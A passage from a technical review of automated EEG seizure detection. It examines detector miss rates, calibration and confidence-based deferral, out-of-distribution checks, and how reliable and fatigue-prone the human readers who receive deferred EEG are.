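The detector did worst at home, where automated reading would save the most work, even though it had trained on nearly 600 days of home recordings from the same company. It missed 62% of seizures at home. The patients whom Viana and colleagues followed left 52% of their seizures out of their diaries. These figures come from different patients and different seizures, but an algorithm that works alone ought to be clearly better than a diary.

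Averaging three networks cut false detections at home from 6.5 to 2.5 a day, but sensitivity fell from 47.4% to 38.4%. Many of the false detections came from a few recordings with loose electrodes or similar faults. Some detections counted as false were real seizures that the human labellers had missed. This supports those who distrust human readers, and it means true precision is somewhat higher than the table shows.

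A newer approach turns EEG into video for a model that handles both video and language. *EEG-Video-R1* (November 2026) reports an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, of 56.5% on the 41 Siena recordings. The best of the other EEG models in that comparison reached 24.7%, with nearly 18 times as many false alarms. The 56.5% is impressive for a model trained on recordings of at most 30 minutes, but Sverrisson and Guðmundsson had reached 68.5% on the same patients in January with a much smaller model. The wide lead therefore reflects the weakness of the other models in the comparison more than a new record. All these figures are imprecise because they come from only 47 seizures in 14 patients.

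Detectors also failed unevenly in the 2025 challenge, in which the winner found 37% of seizures. Dan and colleagues found that in 15 of the 65 patients, none of the top five algorithms correctly detected a single seizure. The seizures that most algorithms missed were shorter, with a median length of 48 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for those that most of them found. Similarly, Mathieson, Rennie and colleagues (2016), in *In-depth performance analysis of an EEG based neonatal seizure detection algorithm*, found that an early version of ANSeR was more likely to miss seizures that were short, faint, irregular or confined to few channels.

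Commercial detectors may be better than the challenge entries. Dan and colleagues cite an evaluation in which commercial products found 68% to 81% of seizures, and one of them, Encevis, had an F1 score of 44.1%. The challenge winner's F1 score was 32%. The evaluation used different patients and slightly more lenient scoring than the challenge, so the gap could be smaller than it looks.

A live alarm also has to be early. *RobustSeiz* (2026) points out that the usual scoring counts a seizure as detected even if the alarm comes after much of the time for treatment has passed. A detector that needs 64 seconds of later EEG uses up about a fifth of the five minutes before a convulsion becomes status epilepticus.

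Using an algorithm alone is therefore easiest to defend where nobody would otherwise read the recording, and hardest to defend for counting seizures at home. Its average accuracy is also a poor guide to how it will do on the next patient, who may be one of the 15 in 65 for whom it finds nothing. A hospital could have someone read the first few days of each patient's EEG and let the algorithm work alone only if it finds the seizures there. But the hospital would then be deferring by patient, and would again need a rule for choosing which patients to hand over to a human reader.

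## Do missed seizures look uncertain to the model?

Deferral by confidence recovers a missed seizure only if the detector gave it a low confidence score. Suppose a detector misses 20 seizures, and a reader then checks the tenth of the unmarked EEG with the lowest confidence scores. If the missed seizures mostly have low scores, the reader might find 18 of them. If the scores are unrelated to the misses, the reader will find about two. If the missed seizures have the highest scores, the reader will find none.

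The first view depends entirely on missed seizures having low scores. A rule learned under the second view can catch a seizure the model confidently missed only if similar misses occurred in its training data. The third view's guarantee still holds when there are confident misses, but meeting it requires deferring more cases. In the behind-the-ear study, for example, the clear-pattern detector reached the last seizure only at 50% deferral. If such misses are common, the fourth view's case for reading everything becomes much stronger.

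### What calibration measures can hide

A reliability diagram shows how well a detector's confidence matches its accuracy. To draw one, a developer sorts the segments into bins by confidence and plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the bin's average confidence. If the average confidence in a bin is 95% but only 80% of its predictions are correct, the detector is overconfident.

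The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence:

ECE = sum over bins of (segments in the bin / all segments) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

The ECE can be low even when the detector misses every seizure. Suppose 10 of 1,000 segments contain a seizure, and the detector labels every segment "no seizure" with 99.9% confidence. Its accuracy is 99.0%, so its ECE is only 0.9 percentage points. But the detector estimates the chance of a seizure at 0.1%, when the actual rate is 1%, ten times as high. The costs used for the first view set the lower threshold at 1%, so this error determines whether a reader sees these segments.

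A developer can instead calculate the ECE separately for segments with and without a seizure. On the ten seizure segments, the error is 99.9 points, because the detector was 99.9% confident and always wrong. But the per-class error can be high even when the probabilities are right, if the detector can't tell these seizures from ordinary EEG. If the developer corrects the stated confidence to 99%, the overall ECE falls to zero, yet the error on the seizure segments is still 99 points. Neither figure measures whether the detector is less confident when it misses a seizure than when it is correct, as deferral requires.

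### Two detectors that were nearly always confident

In *Calibration Methods for Automatic Seizure Detection Algorithms*, Borovac, Agustsson and colleagues measured both kinds of error on 16-second segments of EEG. They trained an adult detector on 297 patients at Temple University Hospital and tested it on 120 hours of EEG from 41 others. For newborns, they used 79 recordings totaling about 112 hours, testing each newborn with a detector trained on the rest. The adult and newborn detectors used the same small neural network design, with about 30,000 adjustable parameters.

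Before any correction, the networks gave more than 83% of the segments a confidence above 0.9. Most of the wrong predictions also had a confidence close to 1, and calibration was worse on seizure segments than on non-seizure segments. An earlier study by Borovac, Runarsson and colleagues, *Calibration of Automatic Seizure Detection Algorithms*, found that overconfidence was strongest when the detector mistook a seizure for ordinary EEG, which is the most important error for deferral to catch.

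The researchers tried temperature scaling, ensembles of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout and mixup. Mixup trains the network on blends of two segments. For example, a blend of 70% seizure and 30% seizure-free EEG gets the label 0.7. Such intermediate labels discourage the network from always giving extreme answers. The table shows the calibration errors in percentage points. The per-class columns average the errors on seizure and seizure-free segments.

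| Method | Adults, overall | Adults, per class | Newborns, overall | Newborns, per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.61 | 3.54 | 8.76 | 9.01 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.58 | 3.21 | not tested | not tested |
| Ensemble | 0.62 | 2.02 | 4.72 | 5.40 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.58 | 2.31 | 4.80 | 5.27 |
| Mixup | 4.05 | 3.65 | 1.76 | 7.62 |

Ensembles did best overall. The overall error can mislead on real data, as it did for mixup on newborns. Mixup had the lowest overall error there, at 1.76 points, but the detector was too confident on seizure segments and not confident enough on the others, and the two errors largely cancelled out. The per-class average, which avoids this cancellation, was 7.62 points.

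Temperature scaling and mixup increased the overall calibration error for adults. Borovac and colleagues also calculated an overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and gives more weight to the most confident ones. For adults, it fell from 1.55 points to almost zero with every method, so almost all the remaining error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much.

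These figures depend on how common seizures are in the test data. The researchers cut the seizures into overlapping segments to get more of them, so about 17% of the adult test segments contained a seizure. In continuous EEG, the share might be one in 450. If the detector's probabilities were right for the test set, and seizure and non-seizure EEG each looked the same in both settings, a segment given a 90% chance of seizure in continuous EEG would really have about a 9% chance, and one given 10% would have about 0.1%. The detector would then be overconfident in "no seizure" less often, but people would read some segments unnecessarily.

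### What lower confidence costs in reading time

All four methods lowered the confidence of wrong predictions, but also that of correct ones. The drop was small for ensembles and dropout, and larger for temperature scaling and mixup. Before correction, a hospital that deferred every segment with a confidence below 0.9 would have sent the reader less than 17% of the data, or at most about four hours of EEG per day. Each additional percentage point below the threshold adds about 14 minutes of EEG per day. Borovac and colleagues published confidence histograms but no deferral rates, so the total increase is unknown.

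For temperature scaling, the extra reading brings no advantage over raising the threshold, because with two classes scaling leaves the order of the segments unchanged. Calibration is also a poor guide to accuracy. In an extreme example, *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures* (2026) tested large pretrained EEG models on recognising imagined movements. The models were so overconfident that they needed temperatures of 3.5 to 9.5, compared with about 1.03 for an ordinary network. After scaling, one of them was about as well calibrated as networks that were much more accurate.

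Ensembles and dropout can change the order, and an example from the earlier study suggests that this helps. In a 56-minute recording of a newborn, three experts agreed on seven seizures. Without dropout, the detector confidently marked long stretches of seizure-free EEG as seizure. With dropout, it clearly detected three seizures, and two more were easy to find by checking the stretches where the probability was near 0.5. A reader who checked both the detections and the uncertain stretches would still have missed at least two of the seven. In this one recording, some missed seizures looked uncertain and others didn't.

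### When rare conditions make deferral look harmful

In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) studied deferral in models that used health records and chest X-rays from intensive care to predict which of 25 conditions a patient had. The main model's calibration error averaged about 2% overall, but 49% among patients who had the condition in question and 9% among those who did not.

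The researchers then set aside the cases with the most uncertain predictions and used the AUROC to measure how well the model ranked the rest. The AUROC averaged 0.705 over all coverages, compared with 0.739 when the model decided every case, although removing uncertain cases should raise it. It fell most for conditions with a high calibration error among the patients who had them, and two other model designs showed the same pattern.

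Lechuga López and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence about rare conditions. For some conditions, a simpler explanation is that the model could barely recognise them. For "other upper respiratory disease", the calibration error was 92% among patients with the disease, 5.5% among patients without it and 0.7% overall. A model that gave almost everyone a 5% to 8% chance of having the disease would produce similar figures. Those probabilities would be nearly right on average, so recalibration couldn't help much. Temperature scaling left the average AUROC at 0.705. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised it to 0.764, but the overall calibration error more than doubled. The gains varied a lot between conditions and were rarely statistically significant.

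AUROC can also fall without deferral causing more missed diagnoses. When a condition is rare, most predicted probabilities lie well below 0.5, so the patients the model is most uncertain about are usually those most likely to have the condition. Among the remaining patients, those who have it are the hardest to recognise, so the model's AUROC falls. But deferral would send the patients at highest risk to a doctor, as intended. The study's measures cover only the cases the model kept, so they describe abstention better than deferral. For seizure detection, the useful measure is the share of the model's missed seizures that fall in deferred segments.

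### A study in which every missed segment was deferred

*An integrated calibration–uncertainty framework for improving the reliability of deep learning models* (Seoni, Molinari and colleagues, 2026) reports results that come close to this measure. The team trained a network on 4-second segments from children in Boston and estimated its uncertainty using Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs per segment. Deferring the most uncertain segments raised accuracy from 91.7% to 99.6% on the 74% that the network kept.

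They measured uncertainty as entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, and deferred segments above 0.72. With two classes, an entropy of 0.72 corresponds to a confidence of 80%, so this is Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.2 for deferring. They chose the threshold on two validation patients by maximising accuracy × coverage^0.1, which puts far more weight on accuracy than on saving work.

Before deferral, the network missed 13% of the seizure segments, or about 20 of 157. It missed no seizures among the segments it kept, so its confidence was below 80% on every segment it had missed. This is the best direct evidence that missed seizures look uncertain to the model.

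The network with the best calibration was not the best at deferral. Dropping 30% of the units gave the lowest calibration error, but accuracy after deferral was 98.9%, with 69% of segments kept. Seoni and colleagues preferred dropping 10%, which balanced calibration against how well entropy separated right from wrong predictions. Choosing by separation alone gave the same accuracy and kept 72%, so also considering calibration kept only five more segments out of review.

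*DRU-Mixer* (November 2026) reports a similar result for the brief epileptic discharges that occur between seizures. It also used dropout, and a wrong prediction had higher uncertainty than a correct one about 89% of the time. That figure combines missed discharges with false detections, so it could be lower for one of them alone.

### What 99.6% would mean over a whole day

The test set in the Boston study was very small and unusually easy. It had 314 segments, or about 21 minutes of EEG, and half of them were from seizures. All the segments came from one girl, whom Seoni and colleagues list as two patients, chb01 and chb21. Guttag (2010), in *CHB-MIT Scalp EEG Database*, the source of the recordings, notes that she was recorded twice, a year and a half apart. The network had not been trained on her, so the test was fair, but it shows how the method works on only one person.

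Even if the 20 or so missed segments were independent and all of them were deferred, the true escape rate could be as high as 14%, by the formula from the third view. The segments were not independent, because they came from one girl's seizures and many were probably neighbours, so the real uncertainty is much larger.

The researchers also left out the hardest EEG, the transitions between seizure and seizure-free activity. Seizure segments had to lie entirely within a seizure, and seizure-free segments had to be at least 30 seconds away from any seizure. Seoni and colleagues acknowledge that a detector in use must also classify the transitions. Its predictions would probably be most uncertain there, so it might need to defer more often around each seizure in a real recording.

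A full day contains 21,600 segments of 4 seconds. If the rates from the test carried over, the results would be:

- The network would defer 26% of them, or 5,616 segments. That is about 6.2 hours of EEG.
- It would decide the other 15,984 itself. Almost all of these contain no seizure, and at 99% specificity it would wrongly mark about 160 of them.

Merging neighbouring detections would reduce the 160, but the total would still be far higher than the clear-pattern detector's 2.9 false detections a day. The assumption that the rates carry over to ordinary EEG is also weak. The deferral rate comes from a set in which half the segments were seizures, and ordinary EEG might be easier or harder for the network. The 99% specificity is based on a single false positive, so one more would have roughly doubled the estimated false-positive rate. Confident false alarms matter here because this scheme,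 unlike the one for behind-the-ear EEG, doesn't send every positive segment to a reader.

### Unfamiliar patients, hospitals and equipment

All the results so far come from EEG that broadly resembles the training data. A detector may be just as confident on EEG from a new patient group or a different amplifier, even though it is much less accurate there. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) compared many methods on several kinds of data and found that uncertainty estimates became less reliable with every method as the data moved further from the training set. Ensembles remained the most reliable, while temperature scaling worked well only when the data differed slightly from the training set.

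Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer (2020), in *Knowing When You Don't Know*, instead proposed measuring how far a new EEG lies from the training data. They developed the idea in *TRUST-LAPSE* (2022), with a seizure detector trained on 60-second clips from Stanford patients aged 20 to 60. The method compares the outputs of one of the network's inner layers for a new clip with those for a small sample of training clips. It multiplies a distance, adjusted for each class's spread, by a measure of similarity. A clip unlike anything in the sample gets a high "mistrust" score.

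The researchers tested whether the mistrust score could distinguish new clips of the familiar kind from clips recorded at a children's hospital and at Temple University Hospital. In pairs with one clip of each kind, the unfamiliar clip had the higher mistrust score 77% of the time and the higher dropout uncertainty 65% of the time. It had the lower softmax confidence only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so the detector was usually more confident about EEG from elsewhere. A mistrust threshold that caught 80% of the unfamiliar clips would also flag about a third of the familiar ones.

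To detect lasting changes, Bhaskhar and colleagues compared the mistrust scores of 50 consecutive clips with those of 50 clips from the training sample. In 93% of simulated streams that switched between familiar and unfamiliar EEG, this comparison misjudged fewer than 20% of the clips. A hospital could use such a check to notice that a detector no longer suits its patients. But the test measured only how well the check identified where clips came from, and a detector may still classify unfamiliar EEG correctly. More encouragingly for missed seizures, seizure types absent from the training data also received higher mistrust scores.

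Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, did measure the effect on errors, although their task was to tell normal from abnormal EEG. They altered the test recordings, for example by feeding EEG sampled 200 times a second to a network built for 100, so every wave looked half as fast. They tested the network on equal amounts of original and altered EEG. For the unfamiliarity check, they trained a second network to turn ordinary EEG into random noise and flagged any segment whose output did not have the expected distribution.

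| What the system set aside | Accuracy on original EEG | Share kept | Accuracy on original and altered EEG | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Low-confidence segments | 83.8% | 88.1% | 69.3% | 89.2% |
| Unfamiliar segments | 80.8% | 98.5% | 80.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 84.1% | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% |

Low confidence identified difficult cases in familiar EEG, and the second network detected altered EEG, but neither could replace the other. Even on the original recordings, accuracy dropped among the segments with the highest confidence, so some errors can't be caught with any practical confidence threshold. If a whole recording is altered, the unfamiliarity check would defer nearly all of it, and the right response is to correct the equipment settings rather than read everything by hand.

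A loose or drying electrode is a more common problem. *RobustSeiz* added the kind of slow electrical noise this causes to recordings from Temple. At the strongest setting, one detector's sensitivity fell from 57% to 6%, and its false alarms fell to 4% of their usual rate. With so few alarms, this would look to the staff like a quiet night. The detector's average certainty, measured by how often five dropout runs agreed, went up.

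The cause lies in the detector's preparation of the signal. It divides each channel by its standard deviation, which the slow noise has inflated, and later filters out most of the noise. The EEG that remains is too small by a factor of

1 / √(1 + noise variance / EEG variance).

If the noise has 3.5 times the standard deviation of the EEG, the brain signal shrinks to 27% of its normal size. A strong seizure then resembles quiet background EEG, and the detector labels it as non-seizure with high confidence. In the two detectors with dropout, disturbances clearly reduced accuracy in 53 cases. Certainty fell in only 13 of these and rose in 23.

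This is serious evidence against relying on confidence alone, but the measure of certainty exaggerates the problem. *RobustSeiz* counted a dropout run as a vote for "seizure" only if its probability was at least 0.8. Five runs that all gave 0.7 would therefore count as complete agreement on "no seizure", even though a rule that used the probabilities directly would rank that segment near the top for review. The changes in average certainty were also tiny, mostly between 0.001 and 0.01, and the noise was simulated.

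Newer models still need such tests. In *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (2026), large pretrained EEG models lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar data, especially recordings from the ear. The study did not test whether their confidence also fell. Conformal prediction does not solve the problem by itself either. When Chatterjee and colleagues tested it on new patients, its prediction sets included the correct label less often than they were meant to.

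### The experiment that would settle it

On familiar EEG with a good signal, most missed seizures probably look uncertain to the model. The least confident tenth of the behind-the-ear recordings contained about 70% of the clear-pattern detector's misses, and the Boston study found all missed seizures in the quarter of cases that were deferred. On unfamiliar or damaged recordings, confidence is a poor guide to errors and can be misleading. Most of the evidence for this concerns average confidence or where a recording came from, and very little shows how individual missed seizures rank by confidence.

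A direct test would use continuous recordings from patients and hospitals not included in training. The researchers would fix the detector and its confidence score beforehand, find every seizure the detector missed, and record how much of the unmarked EEG a reader would have to check before reaching each one. They should report results separately for recordings with poor signals. They should also compare softmax confidence with an ensemble, an unfamiliarity score, and simply lowering the detection threshold.

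Suitable recordings already exist from the 2025 detection challenge, in which the winner missed roughly 250 seizures. The organisers would need the detectors' scores as well as their final detections. If 70% of the winner's misses fell in the tenth of stretches where it was least confident, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, or somewhat more because the seizures came from only 65 patients. Confidence would be a sound basis for deferral on new patients if the share were 90% or more, but no better than checking stretches at random if it were near 10%.

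## How reliable is the reader who receives the deferred cases?

Deferring a seizure that the model would have missed only helps if the reader recognises it. Becker and colleagues assume that the reader always does, and most published results on deferral depend on the same assumption. EEG experts disagree about seizures too often for this to be realistic, and people may also judge a case differently when they know that a model has deferred it.

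### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two readers give the same answer, but it can mislead when seizures are rare. *Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists* (Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues, 2021) reports 97% agreement on seizures and status epilepticus across 1,528 recordings of 20 minutes. Two readers who each marked seizures in 15 of every 1,000 recordings, but never in the same recording, would also agree on 97%.

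Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. Ansari, Cherian and colleagues (2019), in *NeoGuard*, give the formula

kappa = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e),

where *p*_o is the share of cases on which the readers agree, and *p*_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same mix of answers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

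Stevenson, Clancy and colleagues (2015), in *Interobserver agreement for neonatal seizure detection using multichannel EEG*, use an example with 100 minutes of EEG. One reader marks 30 minutes as seizure and the other marks 35, with an overlap of 15. They agree on those 15 minutes and on 50 seizure-free minutes, so *p*_o is 0.65. The agreement expected by chance is 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.56, so kappa is 0.09 / 0.44, or only 0.20. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two readers. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, so it doesn't drop as low as kappa when one answer is very rare.

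### How far experts agree

The most useful adult study for deferral is *Seizure Detection* (Scheuer, Wilson and colleagues, 2021), because its readers marked whole recordings. Three specialists independently read 120 recordings from an epilepsy ward, 2,805 hours in total, without video. They marked 411 different seizures. All three marked 133 of these, two marked 68, and only one marked each of the other 210 (51%).

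On average, a reader found 77% of the seizures that a colleague had marked, and marked 0.8 seizures a day that the colleague had not. Each recording counts equally toward the 77%, whether it has dozens of disputed seizures or a single clear one. The readers had no time limit and knew that the researchers would compare their marks, so Scheuer and colleagues expect everyday reading to be worse. Two of the researchers work for Persyst, whose detector the study found comparable to the readers.

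Readers don't always agree with themselves either. Castellano, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Expert Agreement on Identification and Characterization of Electrographic Seizures*, showed clips of the same 411 events to 19 epilepsy specialists. For half of the events, at most about six of the 19 saw a seizure. Three of the specialists had done the original reading, and the kappas between their new and earlier marks were 0.45, 0.55 and 0.67. Some of that inconsistency may come from seeing a clip instead of the whole recording.

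Agreement is also limited in intensive care, where many patterns lie between seizure and non-seizure. In *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns*, Jing, Ge and colleagues (2023) had 30 experts sort 10-second segments into seizures, four related patterns and "other". The experts scored 50,697 segments from 2,711 EEGs, though most experts scored only some of them. Pairs of experts agreed on 52% of segments on average (kappa 0.42), and individual experts agreed with the group's consensus on 65% (kappa 0.61).

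Scheuer and colleagues also cite a study in which five readers marked 50 intensive-care recordings. When one reader marked an event as a seizure, another reader also marked it 75.5% of the time if it met a strict definition of a seizure, but only 34.6% of the time if it didn't.

Disagreement can also affect drug trials. In *Pitfalls of using video‐EEG for a trial endpoint in children* (2024), local investigators judged that seven young children had enough seizures to qualify for a trial. The trial's central reader agreed on only two.

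Agreement among experts reading newborn EEG ranges from very good to poor across studies. Stevenson and colleagues had three experts read 4,066 hours of EEG from 70 newborns, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.83. For 61 of the 70 newborns, all three agreed on whether there were any seizures. They disagreed most often on seizures shorter than 30 seconds. *Interrater agreement in visual scoring of neonatal seizures based on majority voting*, by Dereymaeker, Ansari and colleagues, reports a kappa of only 0.39 among four experts who judged 1,919 events from 71 newborns. The experts were unanimous on 44% of the events, split three to one on 36% and evenly on 20%.

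### Deferral removes the easy cases

The two newborn studies differ most in what their experts judged. Stevenson's experts read entire recordings, most of which plainly contained no seizure. Dereymaeker's experts saw only the events a detector had flagged and the seizures it had missed. This selection is closer to what a reader receives from a deferral system.

The selection of segments alone can substantially change how well readers appear to agree. Suppose two readers judge 100 difficult segments of 10 seconds each. Both see a seizure in 35, neither does in 35, and they disagree on 30. They agree on 70%, would agree on 50% by chance, and have a kappa of 0.40. Now add 900 easy segments that both readers call seizure-free. They agree on 97% of the 1,000, would agree on 90.5% by chance, and kappa rises to 0.68, although the readers are no better at the difficult segments. A deferral rule does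 the reverse by keeping the 900 easy segments for the model and sending the reader the other 100.

Selection explains only part of the difference between the newborn studies. Dereymaeker's set had more short seizures, and the experts saw still images that showed only the first minute of each event in detail. Stevenson and colleagues also measured agreement second by second, which gave long stretches of quiet EEG a lot of weight.

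Some direct evidence indicates that detectors and experts have difficulty with the same seizures. The Persyst detector found 78% of the seizures that any given reader had marked, but 90% of those that at least two readers had marked. It therefore missed disputed seizures more often. The detectors in the 2025 challenge also tended to miss shorter seizures.

The events that human readers dispute and the ones a detector defers are unlikely to overlap completely. A detector may defer a stretch of chewing artefact that a person recognises at once, and deferral works best on such cases. If most of the deferred EEG is like this, the reader will do much better on it than the disputed events suggest.

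### What "correct" means when experts vote

Researchers usually settle disagreements by a majority vote, and the result can depend on who votes. For *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026) collected 604 EEGs recorded with a ten-electrode headband. Five experts read all of them, and two more read 382. Agreement between the readers, measured by AC1, was 0.67 to 0.68. A majority of all the available readers found status epilepticus in 8 recordings. When only three of the five voted, the number ranged from 4 to 18, depending on which three were chosen.

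At least 80% of the experts agreed on 582 of the 604 recordings, but in only two of those did they agree that status epilepticus was present. When the majority judgment of their colleagues was used as the standard, individual experts found between 12.5% and 100% of the status epilepticus cases. Some of the authors work for Ceribell, which makes the headband and detection software used in the study.

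A skilled reader can still score low against a vote. Jing and colleagues found that a single ROC curve explained about 95% of the variation in experts' true and false positive rates. The experts were about equally good at telling the patterns apart, but some needed stronger evidence than others before they marked one. If so, a hospital could raise a reader's sensitivity by asking the reader to mark anything suspicious in a deferred block, though false alarms would also increase. A deferral rule that learns from a reader's errors, as in the second view, might mostly learn how much evidence the reader needs before marking a pattern.

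Adding voters makes a label more stable, but it doesn't settle what counts as a seizure. Osorio, Lyubushin and Sornette (2011) point out in *Automated Seizure Detection* that no universally accepted definition exists. They ran four detection methods on nearly seven days of EEG recorded inside one patient's skull, and how well the methods agreed varied with the length of the seizure, so software can't settle the question by itself either.

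The labels in the behind-the-ear study are more reliable than most, because the neurologist used video and the full EEG to mark the seizures. But only one person decided which 114 seizures were recognisable in the behind-the-ear recordings, and another neurologist might have chosen a somewhat different set.

### The behind-the-ear scheme with an imperfect reader

If the deferred blocks hold 99% of the seizures and the reader recognises 90% of those, the system finds 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89%, of all seizures. The system's sensitivity cannot exceed the reader's, because a seizure counts as detected only after the reader confirms it.

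The table applies several reader sensitivities to the clear-pattern detector. The 90% is an assumption. The 86% comes from *Using a standalone ear-EEG device for focal-onset seizure detection*, in which two people reviewed recordings from a device worn in the ear. The 77% is the average in the study by Scheuer and colleagues, and the 59% comes from the readers who checked flags from behind-the-ear recordings for Bhagubai and colleagues.

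| Deferral rate | Perfect reader | 90% reader | 86% reader | 77% reader | 59% reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 89% | 80% | 77% | 69% | 53% |
| 36% | 99% | 89% | 85% | 76% | 59% |
| 50% | 100% | 90% | 86% | 77% | 59% |

The 59% is probably too low here, because Bhagubai and colleagues included seizures that are hard to recognise in recordings from behind the ear. The 86% might be too high, since it comes from only 44 seizures and a different device.

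At a deferral rate of 36%, about one of the 114 seizures lies in EEG that nobody reads. A reader with 90% sensitivity misses 11 of the others. Improving the deferral rule could therefore recover at most one seizure, while a better reader could recover up to 11.

The figures in the table also depend on the reader being equally good at recognising all deferred seizures. The seizures that the detector failed to flag are probably harder to recognise. Suppose the reader recognises 95% of the flagged seizures and 75% of the rest. Deferring 36% of the data then raises detection sensitivity from 61% to 87%, a gain of 26 percentage points instead of the 35 that a perfect reader would achieve.

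Readers also let some false alarms through. In the study by Bhagubai and colleagues, they accepted about 6.5 of the 43 false flags per day, or 15%. At that rate, they would mistakenly confirm about 0.4 of the clear-pattern detector's 2.9 false flags a day, nearly as many as the real seizures, which occurred once every two days. When the readers also saw the heart signal, their false detections fell from 6.5 to 2.4 a day and their sensitivity rose slightly, to 62.2%.

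### What people do when a model defers to them

These calculations assume that a reader is as accurate on deferred cases as in ordinary reading. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether what people are told about a deferred case affects their accuracy. They showed 198 online participants photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether an animal was present. Each participant judged 80 photographs that a model had deferred, half of which the model would have got wrong. Some photographs came with no message, some with the model's prediction, some with a note that the model had deferred, and some with both.

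With no message, participants were right 58.4% of the time. The note alone raised this to 61.9%, perhaps because people looked more carefully at photographs they expected to be hard. Averaged over photographs with and without the note, showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. The drop came from photographs that the model got wrong, where participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% under the other conditions.

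People also found the photographs difficult. Individual volunteers who had labelled the larger collection were right about 96% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the two groups were different people and the researchers had deliberately included many of the model's errors among these photographs. But it shows that a person's average accuracy can be much higher than their accuracy on deferred cases.

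Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found a less favourable effect in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute breathing failure, based on written case descriptions. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none. Each clinician handled three cases without AI, then six more with it. For those six, one group saw all the model's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions likely to do harm, about 89% of which were wrong. The table covers only the conditions with such predictions.

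| Measure | No AI | Harmful predictions shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The second column shows automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Deferral removed the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. Clinicians had to confirm that they understood the message before they could continue, but some may have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, so training may help.

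Missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups. Because the cases without AI always came first, this rise could partly reflect clinicians taking less care as the survey went on, rather than an effect of the AI. A third group without AI throughout would have separated the two explanations.

It is unclear which result applies better to EEG. Jabbour's clinicians could see predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may have drawn attention away from the deferred one. An EEG reader, like Bondi's participants, has only one question to answer about each deferred case. But if deferral added 11 points to the reader's miss rate, a reader who would otherwise catch 90% of seizures in the deferred blocks would catch 79%, and the behind-the-ear system would find 78% of all seizures instead of 89% at 36% deferral.

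### Rare seizures, false alarms and tiredness

People tend to miss a target more often when it is rare, a well-known effect in visual search experiments. This makes a high deferral rate less attractive than it appears, because seizures become rarer among the deferred blocks as the rate rises. In the behind-the-ear scheme, roughly one flagged block in ten contains a seizure, compared with about one deferred block in 70 at 11% deferral and about one in 200 at 36%. Seizures would be rarer still for a reader of the full recording, at roughly one block in 550. But the reader's sensitivity may well fall as the deferral rate rises, and the table above ignores this.

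Frequent false alarms can have a similar effect. They can cause alarm fatigue, in which staff start to ignore true alarms as well. In the study by Alsherbini and colleagues, Ceribell's software flagged seven of the eight recordings that the majority had labelled as status epilepticus. At its specificity of 93.9%, it would also have flagged about 36 others, so only about one alert in six was right. Pavel and colleagues set a high alarm threshold in their newborn trial to avoid alarm fatigue. It may also explain why the specialists rejected all the flags in one recording, of which six were correct and 99 were false.

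Accuracy can also fall as a reader tires. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses a published curve in which radiologists' sensitivity on mammograms falls from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings. At 36% deferral, one day of one patient's EEG produces about 104 blocks. If an EEG reader's sensitivity fell in the same proportion, from 90% to 76%, the system would find only about 75% of seizures by the end of that day's blocks. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because 104 blocks take about 20 minutes to read and 100 mammograms take much longer. But tiredness could become a problem over several patients. Stevenson and colleagues encouraged their experts to stop after two hours and rest for at least an hour, and a hospital could easily do the same.

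### Making the reader more reliable

The most direct remedy is to have two people read the deferred cases. Counts from Scheuer and colleagues give a rough estimate of the benefit. One reader marked about 249 of the 411 seizures on average (61%), and two readers together marked about 341 (83%). However, about 140 of those 341 were marked by only one of the study's three readers. A hospital that counted only the seizures both readers marked would be left with about 156. A second reader helps most when either reader's mark is enough to prompt a closer look.

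For the behind-the-ear scheme, adding a second reader is probably a better use of time than deferring more cases. At 11% deferral, a reader who detects 90% of seizures misses about ten in the deferred blocks. A second reading of those blocks takes about 23 hours for all 220 days. If the two readers' errors were independent, it would find about nine of the missed seizures, at 2.5 hours each. Raising the deferral rate to 36% would take about 51 hours and find about ten more seizures, at 5 hours each. Even if the second reader found only half of the missed seizures, the second reading would still take slightly less time per seizure. Scheuer and colleagues also expect repeated independent reading to find more seizures, but they didn't test it on deferred EEG.

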